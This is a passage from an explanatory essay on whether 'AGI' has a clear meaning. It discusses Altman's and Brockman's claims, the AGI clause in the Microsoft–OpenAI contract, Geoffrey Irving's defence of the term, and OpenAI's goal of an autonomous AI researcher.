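Neither question matches the definitions that compare AI with an adult or a worker. An AI that could do every remote job would fail the stronger test if it couldn't control a robot, and a robot that passed the test might still be unable to get a bathroom redecorated over two weeks. Both questions also require somebody to test the system and announce the results, so a capable AI might not count for a while because nobody had tested it on an old video game.

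These tests are odd, but they are better than none. In April 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said that AGI would arrive "within three to five years" (Fortune, 2025), or between April 2028 and April 2030. Without criteria set in advance, Schmidt and a critic could look at the same system in 2030 and disagree about whether he had been right.

### Is "AGI" mainly a marketing term?

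Siegler reads Brockman's announcement as an attempt to use the term AGI to OpenAI's advantage. Altman's statements give this view some support. According to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he explained that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", so a customer can learn very little about a product from it.

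OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used the term "AGI" to determine when Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology, which is an unusual role for a marketing term. The Decoder finds it ironic that executives at both companies dismissed the term while deals worth billions of dollars depended on it. Its use in the contract doesn't show that the term had a clear meaning.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has a better defence of the term. He argues that a vague destination still gives a clear direction from far away and becomes ambiguous only on arrival. Somebody driving from Madrid to the Alps knows to head north-east, and needs the name of a village only once they reach the foothills.

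This explains how the term could be useful to researchers and still fail in a contract. In 2010, when Demis Hassabis hesitated to say "AGI" on stage, the term only had to distinguish the goal of building a system that could learn many things from that of building a better chess program. Microsoft and OpenAI needed to know when AGI had arrived, and Irving would expect the term to be least helpful for that.

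His defence is weaker now that AI's abilities are so uneven, because progress towards one definition of AGI is no longer always progress towards the others. Training a model on research mathematics and teaching it to improve at a job over several months are different projects that bring it closer to meeting different definitions. A company that says in 2026 that it is working towards AGI therefore reveals less about its plans than it would have in 2010.

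Replacing "AGI" with another term doesn't solve the problem either. In late 2025, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, they planned to "define what that means" then, rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. Unless they publish their criteria first, outsiders will find it as hard to check whether OpenAI has succeeded as they did when Brockman announced the AGI era.
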